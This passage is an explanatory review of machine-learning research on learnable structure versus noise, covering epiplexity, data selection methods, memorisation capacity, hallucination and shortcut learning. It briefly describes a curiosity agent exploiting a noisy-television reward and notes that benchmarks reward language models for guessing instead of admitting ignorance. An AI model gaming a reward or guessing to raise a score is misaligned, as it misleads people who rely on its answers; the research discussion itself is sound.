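To test this, the researchers compared a model that predicted the final row directly with a looped model that worked through the intermediate rows first, much as a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. Below a certain budget, the direct model gave the shorter total code, probably because the looped model couldn't complete all the steps. The direct model's measured structure rose as the budget grew. Above that budget, the looped model suddenly gave a much shorter code containing much less structure.

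According to the paper, the looped model probably learned the rule itself, while the direct model had learned shortcuts, such as how particular travelling patterns behave when they collide. This is an inference from code lengths, but the sudden drop is hard to explain otherwise.

The paper uses this idea to define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. A system is emergent if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs more structure than the other to predict many steps, and this gap keeps growing with the size of the system. The paper's main candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with gliders and other moving objects, but nobody has proved that it meets the definition. The rule 54 experiment is evidence that emergent systems exist, but it used rows of a fixed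 size, so it can't establish how the gap grows.

More computation therefore doesn't always uncover more structure. According to the paper, it usually should for natural data, because the equivalent of brute force would be to simulate the underlying physics. Even so, a high measurement might mean that the data have a short explanation that needs more computation than the observer has.

### Chess in two orders

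In theory, the order of the data matters to an observer with limited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tested this by training networks on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. Networks that predicted the result from the starting row reached the lowest possible loss, but those that predicted the starting row from the result stayed above it at every row length.

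In a more natural case, the researchers took chess games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. The moves determine the position mechanically, but a network that sees the position first has to predict moves that could have led there.

With enough computation, the position-first order left more randomness and produced more measured structure. At small compute budgets, the two orders gave the same results, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

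The researchers then trained both networks further on two new tasks. The networks did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. But the network trained on the position-first order, which had the worse training loss, was clearly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much.

The paper attributes the position-first network's advantage to a richer representation of the board, which it argues a network must build to predict moves from a position. But the evaluation task presents each position in the notation that this network had received as input at the start of every game, while the other network had only produced it as output at the end. Training on this input format could account for some or all of the advantage, so the result is weaker evidence for a link between structure and transfer than it first appears.

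### Text, chess games and images

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compared large datasets of web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess, and small pictures from CIFAR-5M. It trained networks of up to 160 million parameters and measured them with requential coding, within a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Web text contained the most structure, followed by chess and then the pictures, even though the pictures had the most total information.

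Over 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was random, mainly because the exact value of each pixel is hard to predict. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three datasets, so the high percentage does little to set pictures apart. The datasets differ in how many bits of structure they hold, but those counts are hard to interpret. The estimate grows with the size of the dataset, and the figure's caption gives that size as 1 billion tokens each, while the main text gives it as 5 billion.

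A second comparison extrapolated published learning curves to a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, roughly the computation used to train the language model Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most structure. Video had less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much.

Images had considerably more learnable structure when encoded with vector quantisation, which replaces small patches with entries from a learned list. The paper suggests that this lets a network focus on shapes and objects instead of exact pixels. The ranking therefore depends on how the data are encoded, and the same images could rank higher under a different encoding.

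The paper argues that these differences in measured structure help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images does not. The rankings are consistent with this explanation, but they cover only a few kinds of data. Text and images also differ in many other ways, and the rankings can't show which difference matters.

### Learning progress and the noisy television

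Researchers who study curiosity have long faced a similar problem in telling learnable data from noise. Suppose an agent explores a building and earns a reward whenever it sees something it failed to predict. The reward encourages it to visit new rooms, until it finds a television showing random static. The static never becomes predictable, so the agent can collect rewards indefinitely by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and a standard reference is *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2019) by Yuri Burda and colleagues.

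Jürgen Schmidhuber's remedy, which he developed from the early 1990s onwards, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of surprise:

learning progress = loss before training − loss after training

The agent gets a reward only for observing something it can't yet predict but can learn to predict. It gets none for watching static, because its loss doesn't fall, and it soon gets none for watching a blank wall, because its loss is already close to zero.

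Estimated structure, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, is closely related to accumulated learning progress. Each fall in the loss lowers the baseline for every token seen so far, so the same improvement adds more to the area later in training.

Learning progress has its own weakness, because it can reward memorisation. If we measure the loss on the frames of static that the agent has just trained on, the loss can fall because the agent has memorised them, so we have to measure it on other data.

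### Choosing training data

Companies train language models on mixtures of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources, and choose the proportions largely by trial and error. One automatic method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), favours sources on which the model's loss is falling quickly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* examined earlier runs that used ADO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 125 billion tokens from the Pile. ADO's mixture had led to better results on other tasks than the Pile's natural proportions had. It also had higher estimated structure, although ADO was not designed to increase it.

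Su and colleagues tested the link between structure and transfer more directly. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the Pile's five largest sources: web pages (PileCC), Wikipedia, the medical archive PubMed, arXiv papers and GitHub code. They then tested each model on seven language tasks without further training. The correlation with average score was 0.88 for estimated structure and 0.01 for the overall size of the trained parameters, which they checked for comparison.

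That correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only five points. By the usual approximation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99. A simpler explanation is that some of the datasets resemble the tests more closely than others. The tests consist mostly of everyday English, which web pages resemble far more than code or mathematical papers do. PileCC, which is made up of web pages, ranked highest on both measures, and arXiv and GitHub ranked lowest. Su and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

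Their selection method, EpiSelect, tries to maximise estimated structure during training. Every 1,000 steps, it fits a power-law learning curve to each source and predicts how much the area would grow with one more token from it. If the sources don't affect one another, this growth is

α × (L − ε)

where L is the current loss on that source, ε is the estimated floor and α is the exponent of the learning curve. For example, a source with a loss of 3, a floor of 1 and an exponent of 0.3 scores 0.6. A source of pure noise scores zero however high its loss is, because its loss is already at the floor, and so does a source that the model has mastered. ADO's formula also contains this product but divides it by the number of tokens already seen from the source.

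EpiSelect samples each source in proportion to e raised to its score. In the example, the first source would get 1.8 times the weight of the noise, so the method samples promising sources more often without dropping the others. The full version also estimates how much training on one source helps with another. Only a few of these effects were strong, and they often held in only one direction.

Before testing EpiSelect, Su and colleagues found a problem with the Pile as a benchmark. PileCC makes up 41 per cent of the version they used, and a model trained on PileCC alone did better than one trained on ADO's selection. They could predict each selection method's performance from how it sampled PileCC. This also weakens the earlier ADO result, because extra web text might explain both the higher structure and the better scores.

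They therefore moved to the Common Pile, a collection of 30 sources of openly licensed text in which no source dominates as much. They capped the six largest sources at 2 billion tokens each and trained every model on about 15.7 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
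|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are indistinguishable. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point, which is more than the variation between runs, and it has or ties for the best score on nine of the ten tasks.

About two-fifths of EpiSelect's lead over ADO comes from BBQ, a test of social bias with three possible answers per question. EpiSelect scores 33.4 per cent on it and ADO 31.5, while random guessing would give about 33. Without BBQ, EpiSelect's average lead at the larger size shrinks to about 0.3 points, and at the smaller size ADO is slightly ahead. Both methods beat the natural proportions, so selecting sources by their learning curves seems to help a little, but there is little evidence that maximising structure is the best way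 to select them.

### Generating training data

EpiGen, the second method from Su and colleagues, needs no ready-made sources. It starts with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy, the generator, writes text, and the other, the learner, trains on it. The generator's reward is how much this training lowers the learner's loss on the new text and a random sample of everything the generator has written so far. A standard reinforcement learning method then makes the generator more likely to write the kind of text that received above-average rewards.

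The sample of earlier text matters because the learner trains on each new batch for ten steps and may memorise it. To test the sample's effect, Su and colleagues tried a reward based only on the current batch. They also tried rewarding predictable text and leaving the generator unchanged.

The table gives the perplexity of each generator's text, measured with the original GPT-2, and the share of its four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones. A perplexity of N means that the text's tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among N equally likely tokens. The last two columns give the learner's perplexity on real web text and its average score on seven GLUE language-understanding tasks after further training on those tasks.

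| Training text | Perplexity of the text | Repetition | Learner's perplexity on web text | Learner's GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | – | – | 24.7 | 73.9 |
| Unchanged generator | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| EpiGen | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 76.7 |
| Reward for easy text | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 | 75.9 |
| Reward from current batch only | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 | 76.3 |

For comparison, real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 and a repetition rate of 3.4 per cent. The generator rewarded for easy text ended up repeating itself, and the one rewarded only for the current batch drifted towards noise, like an agent drawn to the television. EpiGen did neither, which is good evidence that its reward design works, because both simpler rewards failed in the ways the theory predicts.

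The evidence that the text is useful is much weaker. An unchanged generator accounts for 2.1 of the 2.8 points that EpiGen gains on GLUE. About four-fifths of EpiGen's gain comes from one task, CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. The original model's score on CoLA had a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs. Every learner also became worse at predicting real text, and EpiGen's learner did worse at this than the one with an unchanged generator. Su and colleagues describe the GLUE results as preliminary.

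When both networks began with random parameters instead of GPT-2's, EpiGen left the GLUE score essentially unchanged, so the generator seems to have drawn on structure that GPT-2 had already learned from real text. Mixing synthetic and real text worked better than using either alone, and GLUE scores were highest when a quarter or half of the text was synthetic.

### Independent evidence

As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated the cellular automaton, chess or data selection experiments. Su and colleagues ran a new test, but it isn't fully independent because Shikai Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote both papers.

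*Compositional Objectives*, a September 2026 paper from the company Kubo Technologies, comes from outside this group and uses a different measure. Estimating epiplexity normally requires a whole training run, which is too slow to use as a training signal on every batch. The paper instead starts from a quick substitute that Zhang and Levin proposed earlier in the year. In this version, an untrained network with fixed random parameters processes an image, and a linear formula is fitted to reproduce the features of a second network, the encoder, from the first network's output. The score is highest when the fitted formula is strong in many independent directions, and training adjusts the encoder to raise the score.

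The researchers trained encoders this way on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort images into 1,000 categories using each encoder's features. Accuracy was 3.2 per cent when the fixed network received whole images and 7.0 per cent when it received eight partly masked versions of each. A third encoder was trained with a score based on how well the formula predicted its features. Its features were far more predictable than the second encoder's, but its accuracy was only 3.3 per cent.

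All three accuracies are low, the averages come from only two training runs, and the switch to masked images also changed other settings. The score isn't the length of any program, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the results on epiplexity. It does raise the possibility that a measure of structure may not always match the usefulness of what a network learns.

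## What neural networks do with pure noise

If noise contains nothing to learn, a network trained on noise should be unable to lower its loss. Transformers trained on 48 steps of the cellular automaton rule 30 were unable to lower theirs. But networks often train on the same examples many times, and after enough passes a network can predict random examples well because it has memorized them.

### Random labels and random pixels

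In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the correct labels and the same settings, it scored 100 per cent on the training set and 85.75 per cent on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

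The networks also fitted the training set when the researchers scrambled each image's pixels in a different order or replaced the images with random pixels. They began to improve sooner on these images than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, so they are easier to tell apart.

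When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had therefore learned the remaining regularity in the data and memorized the random labels.

Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits for each of the network's parameters, so the network could easily store them.

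The result undermined a standard explanation of why networks generalise, which was that a given architecture and training method can fit only a limited range of patterns. One measure of that range, Rademacher complexity, is essentially how well a class of models can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so bounds based on it guarantee nothing about performance on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though its class of models is not simple.

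The ability of neural networks to fit random labels does not rule out generalisation guarantees based on the code length of an individual network. These guarantees give no useful bound for a network that has memorised random labels, but a network with the same architecture that has fitted the correct labels may have a much shorter code, and therefore a stronger guarantee.

### How fitting noise differs from fitting real data

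In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks fit real data the way they fit noise, by storing one example after another. They found several differences.

In one test, researchers trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded which of 1,000 examples it got wrong. With real images, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Some real examples are easy because they fit a pattern that many others share, and random images have no such pattern.

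The time needed to fit the training set also grew much faster with the number of examples when the data contained noise. The network has to store each additional random image separately, whereas an additional real photograph is partly redundant because it provides more evidence of a rule the network is already learning.

When Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined. The network learned the shared patterns first and the random labels later. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, could make random labels harder to fit without reducing the best accuracy on real data.

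Wrong labels aren't always noise, however. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random label errors with human annotators' mistakes on the same images. Networks memorised the human mistakes more easily, probably because people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. Such mistakes have some regularity, even though it leads to the wrong answer.

### Storage capacity in bits per parameter

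Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used noise to measure how much a language model can store. Each training string consisted of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token contains 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits and nothing in it can help predict another string. The number of bits stored is then

information in the dataset − code length of the dataset under the trained network

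Morris and colleagues trained transformers of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of many sizes. The networks stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of bits stored levelled off, and the researchers took each network's maximum as its capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete 704-bit strings. Given a million strings, it could therefore store an average of only about 25 bits per string.

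The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter. It rose only to 3.83 when the researchers used 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16, so most of the added precision didn't store anything. These figures are lower limits, because a better training method might store more.

Other experiments give lower figures:

- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers on random labels.
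- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit on random strings of 100 bits.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies, which found 2 bits when the network saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

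Some of the spread comes from how the researchers count. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as stored only once the network predicted 90 per cent of its bits correctly, while Morris and colleagues included every partial saving. Training time also affects the result, as the biographies show. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the network, and 3.5 is not a universal value.

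Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest network that could store them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would make capacity grow exponentially with width.

But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and grows with the dataset. If the number of entities rises in proportion to the number of facts N, the table has on the order of N log N parameters. The facts also contain on the order of N log N bits, since specifying each one requires identifying one entity out of all of them. The result is therefore compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter.

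Their experiments with structured facts are less ambiguous. When some relations were symmetric, or some facts followed from two others, the same network could store more facts because the regularity reduced the information it had to store.

### Getting better at storing noise

Larger language models memorise text after fewer repetitions. Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect with random bits, which suggests that a better grasp of language is not the only cause. They drew training examples from a fixed list of 100,000 random strings, some far more often than others. The network memorised the rare strings later in training, and after fewer presentations than the common ones had needed.

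After 40,000 steps, the researchers replaced the whole list with new random strings. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, could store some of the new strings after a single presentation.

In the one-layer networks, attention produced a representation that identified which string the network was reading, and the feed-forward layers stored what came next. The evidence is that when the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights in a network that had forgotten the first list, the network recalled strings from that list at an above-chance rate.

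A network can learn something general from random strings because the training stream keeps repeating them. It can learn a method for recognising a string from its beginning and recalling the rest, which works equally well on a new list. This is consistent with the idea that noise contains nothing to learn, because the method exploits the repetition, which gives the stream structure even though the strings themselves are noise.

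### Separating memorisation from generalisation

With real text, a low loss can come from general knowledge of the language or from having stored the passage. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model, which stands in for the true distribution of text. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage x as

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

where H is the length of the shortest description. In practice, they estimate the first term by the reference model's code length for x and the second by the shorter of the two models' code lengths.

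Suppose a passage of 64 tokens takes 1,000 bits to encode if every token is equally likely, 250 bits with the reference model and 200 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves 800 bits. Of these, 50 are unintended memorisation, and the other 750 are generalisation because a good model of the language would have saved them anyway.

The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection of text that included the trained model's data. If the reference model has also stored part of a passage, the method counts those bits as generalisation, so it can understate memorisation.

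Morris and colleagues measured memorisation in networks trained on deduplicated 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Measured against the strongest reference model, memorisation first rose as the dataset grew and then fell. Loss on new text rose as the information in the dataset approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The turning point came at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the network. At 250 bits each, that is 25 million bits, about what the network with 6.86 million parameters could store. The researchers suggest that a network without room for every passage has to use what the passages have in common.

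A model can also reproduce a passage without having stored it. When trained on small datasets, the networks could continue every training sequence correctly from its first 32 tokens. When trained on large datasets, they could do this for only a small share of the training sequences, and for nearly the same share of sequences they had never seen. In those cases, they could predict the continuation from general knowledge.

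The reverse can happen too. In some runs, researchers couldn't extract any training sequences, yet they could use the loss to tell which sequences the network had trained on, with a score of 0.97 where guessing gives 0.5. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for this score and tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They describe its predictions as generally within 0.015, but where it predicted 0.75 the measured scores were 0.71 and 0.66. The formula gets the direction right, and it implies that the loss is almost no help in telling whether an average passage was in a modern language model's training data.

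The average does not apply to text that appears many times in the training data, because the experiments excluded duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues cite findings that commercial language models can reproduce much of the first *Harry Potter* book when given its opening words.

### Simple statistics first

Networks tend to learn the simplest real regularities first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed this as a "distributional simplicity bias". In images, the simplest statistics are the average values of pixels, followed by correlations between pairs of pixels, then relationships among three or more. In text, the simplest are the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, and so on.

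In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by training networks on real data and evaluating them on altered data. They edited photographs so that the pixel averages and correlations matched those of another class, although a person would still recognise the original object. After about a thousand training steps, one network assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This effect faded later in training.

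For language, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They generated text that matched the single-token frequencies of real text but was otherwise random, and more text that matched the frequencies of token pairs. The models' loss on these texts reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to rely on structure that the artificial text lacked. After that it fell again, apparently because the models had become able to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

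Later studies extend the pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that larger models come to depend more on long token combinations and less on short ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much context a model needs to predict each token nearly as well as it would with the full context. Models first learned the tokens that need little context, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar order in image generators.

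The reason networks learn in this order is less certain than the order itself. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that the bias may actually be towards frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just be the frequent ones. Under either explanation, networks would learn random details late, because each detail helps with only one example.

### Does noise always come last?

Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn patterns before they fit noise within a single training run. Morris and colleagues compared networks that had finished training on datasets of different sizes, and they describe models as memorising until their capacity is full and then generalising. These findings are compatible, because a network can learn the shared patterns early and still go on to store every passage if the dataset is small enough.

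Song and Ye tested whether spare capacity is enough to make a network memorise first. Their task was division in modular arithmetic, where each answer is a remainder after dividing by a prime number. They trained small transformers on half of the possible problems and tested them on the rest. They also measured how long the same networks took to fit random answers containing the same amount of information.

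Small networks solved the unseen problems without delay, even when they had room to store all the training answers. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking. Grokking became consistent at roughly the network size where storing random answers took no longer than finding the rule. Storage time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. According to a fitted formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. Larger networks store a given dataset faster because it fills less of their capacity.

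In language models, memorising and generalising overlap. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that most of the mechanisms for reciting text form early, alongside general language ability. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a language model switches from memorising to generalising, because the switch happens at different times for different groups of data. The claim that networks learn patterns before noise therefore holds better for a given set of examples than for a whole training run.

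### Early stopping and repeated data

If a network fits noise late, stopping training early should keep it from fitting much of the noise. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports how much stopping early mattered for two language models trained for 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Loss on held-out text was lowest after about five passes, at 4.97 nats per token for the 134-million-parameter model and 4.89 for the 336-million-parameter model. By the end of training, it had risen to 7.80 and 7.61. Randomly replacing some of the input tokens reduced the rise but didn't prevent it. Each figure comes from a single run.

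These models had ample room to store the text. At its best loss, 4.97 nats per token, the smaller model left about 53 million bits of the corpus unpredicted. At 3.5 bits per parameter, it could store about 470 million bits.

The number of useful passes varies with the model and the training method. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used strong regularisation (training methods that discourage fitting accidental details) and found that the best number was 16 for a model with 140 million parameters, 8 for 257 million and 32 for 664 million. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) made more passes useful by training on smaller batches and packing the documents into new sequences for each pass. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) did so by averaging the predictions of several networks. Its theory attributes the late rise in error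 to variation between networks' predictions, which averaging reduces.

### A rule found, or items stored

When training loss falls, the network may have learned a rule, stored individual examples, or done both. No rule can bring the average loss on new data below the entropy of the source, so if the loss on a large training set falls clearly below that entropy, the network must have stored something about those particular examples.

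Training can reduce a language model's loss even on random strings it has never seen. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished language model, on 704-bit random strings. One model initially needed 1,068 bits to encode such a string, because its predictions were suited to language. Training on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen strings, and no training string fell below 704 bits. The adapter had learned a rule, roughly that the tokens were closer to equally likely than the model had originally predicted.

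Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, so researchers have to use other measurements.

| Measurement | If the network found a rule | If it stored items |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new data from the same source | falls along with the training loss | stays level or rises |
| Code length compared with a model that never saw the item | about the same | shorter |
| Time to fit the data as examples are added | grows slowly | grows quickly |
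| Capacity needed | can be less than the answers contain | at least what the answers contain |

The last row gives unusually direct evidence when it applies. For several primes, the smallest networks that mastered Song and Ye's division task had slightly too few parameters to store the training answers, based on the measured capacity, so they must have used some regularity.

The first row is the easiest to check, but the check fails if the "new" data contain copies of the training data. The second row requires a comparison model that is equally good at everything else. Measuring the complexity of the network's weights isn't enough by itself. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) found that an estimate of the weights' complexity tracked the training loss in small networks. However, they analysed only the period before overfitting,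 because memorisation can also produce a low loss.

In a single pass through data without duplicates, the training loss measures how well the network predicts new data, because the network predicts each example before training on it. A lasting fall in this loss therefore shows that the network has found regularities. From the second pass on, the loss also reflects what the network has memorized from earlier passes.

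## Why structure and usefulness are different things

Some regularities that a network finds in its data are worthless to people or even harmful. People also often want items that follow no rule, which the network has to memorise.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If all 365 dates are equally likely, a birthday takes about 8.5 bits (log2 365) to specify, however well a model has learned the language around it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives randomly generated API keys (passwords that programs use to identify themselves) as an example of data with negligible learnable content, yet an API key is useless unless every character is right.

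In a two-part code, whether a birthday counts as structure or noise depends on how often it appears in the data. Suppose that storing a date in the model takes about 28 bits, 20 to pick out the person among a million and 8.5 for the date. Each mention of the date then needs almost no bits instead of 8.5, so storing it shortens the total code if the date appears at least four times. The model would therefore include Einstein's birthday but leave a date that appears in a single obituary as noise. The number of mentions is a poor guide to importance, since a dangerous allergy may appear only once in a patient's record.

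Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier may have to memorise one-off examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in many poses and surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, but many are rare. A learner often can't predict the label for a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

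In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its label will help with about one in n future examples. If it is far rarer, the label will almost never be useful. A single example doesn't reveal which of these is the case, so a learner that ignores the useless one-off examples will also miss the useful ones. Feldman proves that

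expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

His numerical case has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all of them wrong would add 8 percentage points of error, while guessing randomly among ten equally common classes would add about 7, because a tenth of the guesses would be right. The lowest possible error is about 15 per cent, because some subpopulations never appear in the training set.

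Feldman counts a label as memorised if the trained model predicts it but a model trained without that example probably wouldn't. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, largely prevents memorisation. In a comparison he cites, private training reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, and ordinary training reached 92.8 per cent. The gap fits the theory, but private training also adds random noise, so reduced memorisation may not account for all of it.

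The theory assumes that the rest of the data gives little help in predicting a rare label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well such results carry over to typical datasets. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, networks probably memorise every rare example, including mislabelled ones and others that don't help with any test case.

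### Why language models invent birthdays

A model that has memorised every birthday in its training data still can't determine the others. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

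Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how common such errors should be. This rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. It is roughly the probability that the next example will concern something new, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose that ten training sentences state birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20 per cent, so we should expect about one in five further sentences to concern a new person. A model that has learned to imitate these sentences will give a date for each new person too, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It can still be right about the two people who appeared once, if it has memorised their birthdays.

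Ten sentences are too few for a guarantee. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. For answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W, it compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training distribution.

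With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0 per cent. Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent, so this lower bound is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve. With a million examples, the bound drops to 7.7 per cent.

Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would avoid these errors, but it would be worse at predicting text in which writers state dates. The model with the lowest loss is therefore not the one that gives the most truthful answers.

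Kalai and colleagues stress that this makes errors inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For example, if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent confident.

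The argument doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in training, such as references to books and articles, or to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules.

### Patterns that hold only in the training data

A pattern can be real and easy to learn, yet useless for the intended purpose. Researchers call such patterns shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions image classifiers that detected grass instead of cows, and others that detected a metal token in X-rays instead of pneumonia. If hospitals whose X-rays show a certain token treat more pneumonia patients, the token helps predict the diagnosis in a dataset that combines several hospitals, even though it reveals nothing about a patient's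 lungs.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference for shortcuts with a two-part code for the labels, given the images. One of its examples uses photographs of waterbirds and land birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

Suppose the two types are equally common, so a label takes one bit without the photograph. If the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time, a model that uses only the background needs 0.29 bits per label. If the bird's shape gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, a model that uses shape needs 0.08 bits. But shape is harder to describe. If the shape model is 10,000 bits longer, the total length of model and labels is shorter with shape only when there are more than about 49,000 photographs. If the background also matched 99 per cent of the time, the shape model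 would never give a shorter total, however many photographs of this kind we collected.

More data can also make a model less reliable in new places. A complicated model that combines the bird's shape with clues about where the picture was taken may predict the labels best. With enough data, its better predictions save more bits in encoding the labels than its extra length adds, so the two-part code favours it even though it may fail when those clues change. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be an intermediate range of dataset sizes in which the learner relies on the feature we want it to use.

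They tested this with images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark, which could both help predict the label. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. They then compared the dataset size at which networks switched features with the size at which the two-part code switched. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.976.

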